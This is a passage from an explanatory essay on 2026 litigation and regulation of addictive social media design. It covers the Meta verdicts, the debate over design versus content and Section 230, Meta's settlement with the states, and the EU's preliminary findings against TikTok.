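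Negligence is also easier to prove than embodied value on Miller's account, which requires that a feature have no other reasonable justification. Meta had temporarily banned beauty filters, and some of its staff warned that the filters could harm teenage girls. Zuckerberg testified that he lifted the ban to let users express themselves. If self-expression is a reasonable justification, the filters fail Miller's test for embodying a value. But a company with a good reason for a feature can still be negligent if the risk to children is serious enough and the company does too little to reduce it or warn them.

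### The case against separating design from content

Critics of the verdict think claims about design are really claims about content. Techdirt asks readers to imagine an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying. It argues that nobody would become addicted, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, because these features do nothing without posts that make people want to keep scrolling.

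The example shows that the features need appealing content to work, but it doesn't show that they have no effect of their own. Suppose someone watches videos of paint drying for one minute, with or without autoplay, but watches her favourite series for 60 minutes without autoplay and 80 minutes with it. Autoplay still adds 20 minutes to the series, even though it has no effect on how long she watches the paint. Similarly, few people would play a slot machine that never paid out, but it doesn't follow that the speed of the reels is harmless.

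Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, makes a better version of the objection. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict* (Goldman, 2026), he warns that exposure to such claims jeopardises the whole industry. Techdirt quotes him arguing that a social media service consists of other people's content, so its "design" is a set of editorial decisions about how to present that content. He calls the line between the two "illusory".

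How far this is right depends on the feature. A notification that buzzes at three in the morning disturbs a child's sleep whatever its content. Meta provides the beauty filters itself, so a complaint about them need not mention anyone else's posts. Ranking is the hardest feature to separate from other people's posts, because all a ranking algorithm does is choose which posts people see.

Whether design can be separated from content also depends on the harm. Endless gardening videos might keep a girl awake, but they would be unlikely to make her hate her face. If Kaley's body dysmorphia came from looking at thousands of pictures of other girls, the pictures were part of the cause, and it is hard to see how jurors could explain that harm without considering content, unless they attributed it to the filters.

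Companies can also object on free-speech grounds, though this argument is stronger for their choice of posts than for the features that deliver them, such as infinite scroll. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and newspapers arrange their front pages to sell copies. Few people would want a court to award damages to someone who stayed up all night with a thriller. A company could argue that a feed is a kind of editing and that infinite scroll deserves the same protection, but an endless page expresses very little, whereas a cliffhanger is part of the story.

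Techdirt worries more about who will face such claims next. Every website decides how to display its users' posts, and even "newest first" is a design choice that somebody could blame for an injury. A small forum would probably win such a case, since showing the newest post first is not obviously careless, but it might not be able to afford the legal fees. Section 230 is valuable partly because it ends many lawsuits before the expensive stages begin, and a small site loses that benefit if a plaintiff can avoid the law by calling the complaint a design claim.

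On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, regards social media platforms as products. Its *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* compares them, without mentioning speech, to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. Chargers and airbags are easier cases than platforms because they don't carry other people's writing.

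Techdirt and the campaigners at least agree that a feed is not a neutral tool. Techdirt objects to holding companies liable because it thinks arranging posts is editing, which involves judgement about what matters.

### Weak science and light users

The critics also say the verdicts rest on a doubtful diagnosis of addiction. Techdirt cites the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who describes how researchers disagree. Some think compulsive use is similar enough to addiction to be called that, because people lose control of it and continue despite harm. Others find the evidence of dependency weak, because studies rely on self-reports and many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they already had problems.

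This is a good reason to doubt that most teenagers are addicted, but the jury only had to decide whether two companies had harmed one woman. Nesi accepts that a few people may be addicted. American courts also generally hold a careless defendant responsible for the full injury to an unusually fragile person. For example, a careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones is responsible for all his fractures, even if a sturdier man would have broken nothing.

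The weakness of the science matters more when courts face thousands of plaintiffs, because a link between heavy use and depression doesn't show which plaintiffs' depression the apps caused. In the second bellwether case, R.K.C., a minor from Florida, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before jury selection, and received no money from it. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta had argued that he opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook.

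Jessica Nall, a lawyer who handles technology cases, told Daily Journal that it is much harder to blame infinite scroll for harming someone who used an app for a few minutes a day. Such a plaintiff may have to point to the harmful posts he saw, which makes Section 230 a stronger defence. The distinction between design and content therefore favours plaintiffs who used the apps heavily, even though someone who saw one terrible video in her first five minutes may have suffered more than someone who wasted a year of evenings on harmless ones.

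Kuhl scheduled trials for three more plaintiffs, starting on 28 October. Goldman told Daily Journal that he was not putting much weight on any of these trials until the appeal courts had decided the legal questions. The parties also choose which cases to settle or drop, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a representative sample of the claims.

### New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people. A company can mislead people about any product, however it is designed, so this verdict bears less on design. In the case's second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he ordered the company to pay $567 million into a mental health fund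 for teenagers, limit teenagers' monthly use and restrict notifications. He compared the harm to pollution because it spreads from the platform to families, schools and hospitals. Meta said it would appeal. A $25 billion New Mexico order in October concerned privacy and content moderation rather than addictive design (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

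### Meta settles with 47 states

On 18 August 2026, another trial began in Oakland, California, in which states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, all except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. The District of Columbia and three territories also joined the settlement, so some accounts count 51 jurisdictions.

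Reports of the settlement's size differ, mainly because part of the money is conditional. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and another $5 billion if other major social media companies accept similar protections for young people. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) rounds the maximum to $17 billion, while San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States* puts it at $16.68 billion.

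Some of the limits on users under 18 also depend on Meta's rivals:

| Term | Now agreed | If other platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

This arrangement makes sense if teenagers who can't use Instagram open TikTok instead. It also deals with part of the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students, who feared being the only ones to leave, because a girl misses little if her friends' time runs out when hers does.

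Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, stop showing teenagers the number of likes, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will get prompts that let them turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. They will also get a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and longer pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

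The research supports some of these measures better than others. Autoplay seems to prolong viewing, but it will stay on unless the teenager turns it off. Turning off notifications did not reduce adults' phone use, though a block during lessons could still help pupils concentrate. Hiding likes might reduce value capture, but nobody has yet tested this in a trial.

According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the federal judge approved Meta's agreement with the 29 states in the Oakland case on the day it became public. States that had sued in their own courts needed separate approval, which Massachusetts said it would seek within days. Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the protections for teenagers and a year to introduce better age checks, so many changes are not due until early 2027. Researchers could then compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds,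 much as Britain's lower stake limit for young adults lets them compare 24-year-old gamblers with 25-year-olds.

The settlement is weaker evidence about Instagram than a verdict would have been, because it ended the trial before the jury could decide anything. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or impossible, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). But even a small risk of a huge loss can make settling sensible. A company with a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion faces an average loss of $20 billion, so it might pay $17 billion to avoid that risk. The settlement is also less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta has ten years to pay it.

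The design changes Meta has agreed to are more informative than the money. Instagram for teenagers will run without visible like counts or surgical filters, and with scheduled pauses. Meta would then find it hard to argue that the earlier design is inherent to a photo-sharing app. British online casinos were in a similar position when they had to stop playing celebratory effects when players lost, and the games still worked.

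### TikTok and the European Commission

The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommendation systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can act against a company that failed to look for a risk or did too little about it, without having to find an injured user and prove what caused the injury.

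In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the act. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design or risk a fine of up to 6% of its parent company ByteDance's worldwide turnover. The maximum fine would be about $11 billion, based on ByteDance's reported turnover target of $186 billion for 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

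The European Commission issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on what it calls the "rabbit hole effect". Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the algorithm recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. All three sets of findings are still preliminary, so TikTok can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

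The November finding concerns both design and content, because the harm depends on which videos the algorithm recommends. This does not prevent a finding under European law, which requires the platform to consider what its system does with the videos it actually carries. An American plaintiff with the same complaint would have to persuade a court either that the complaint was not about the videos or, as in *Anderson*, that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech.
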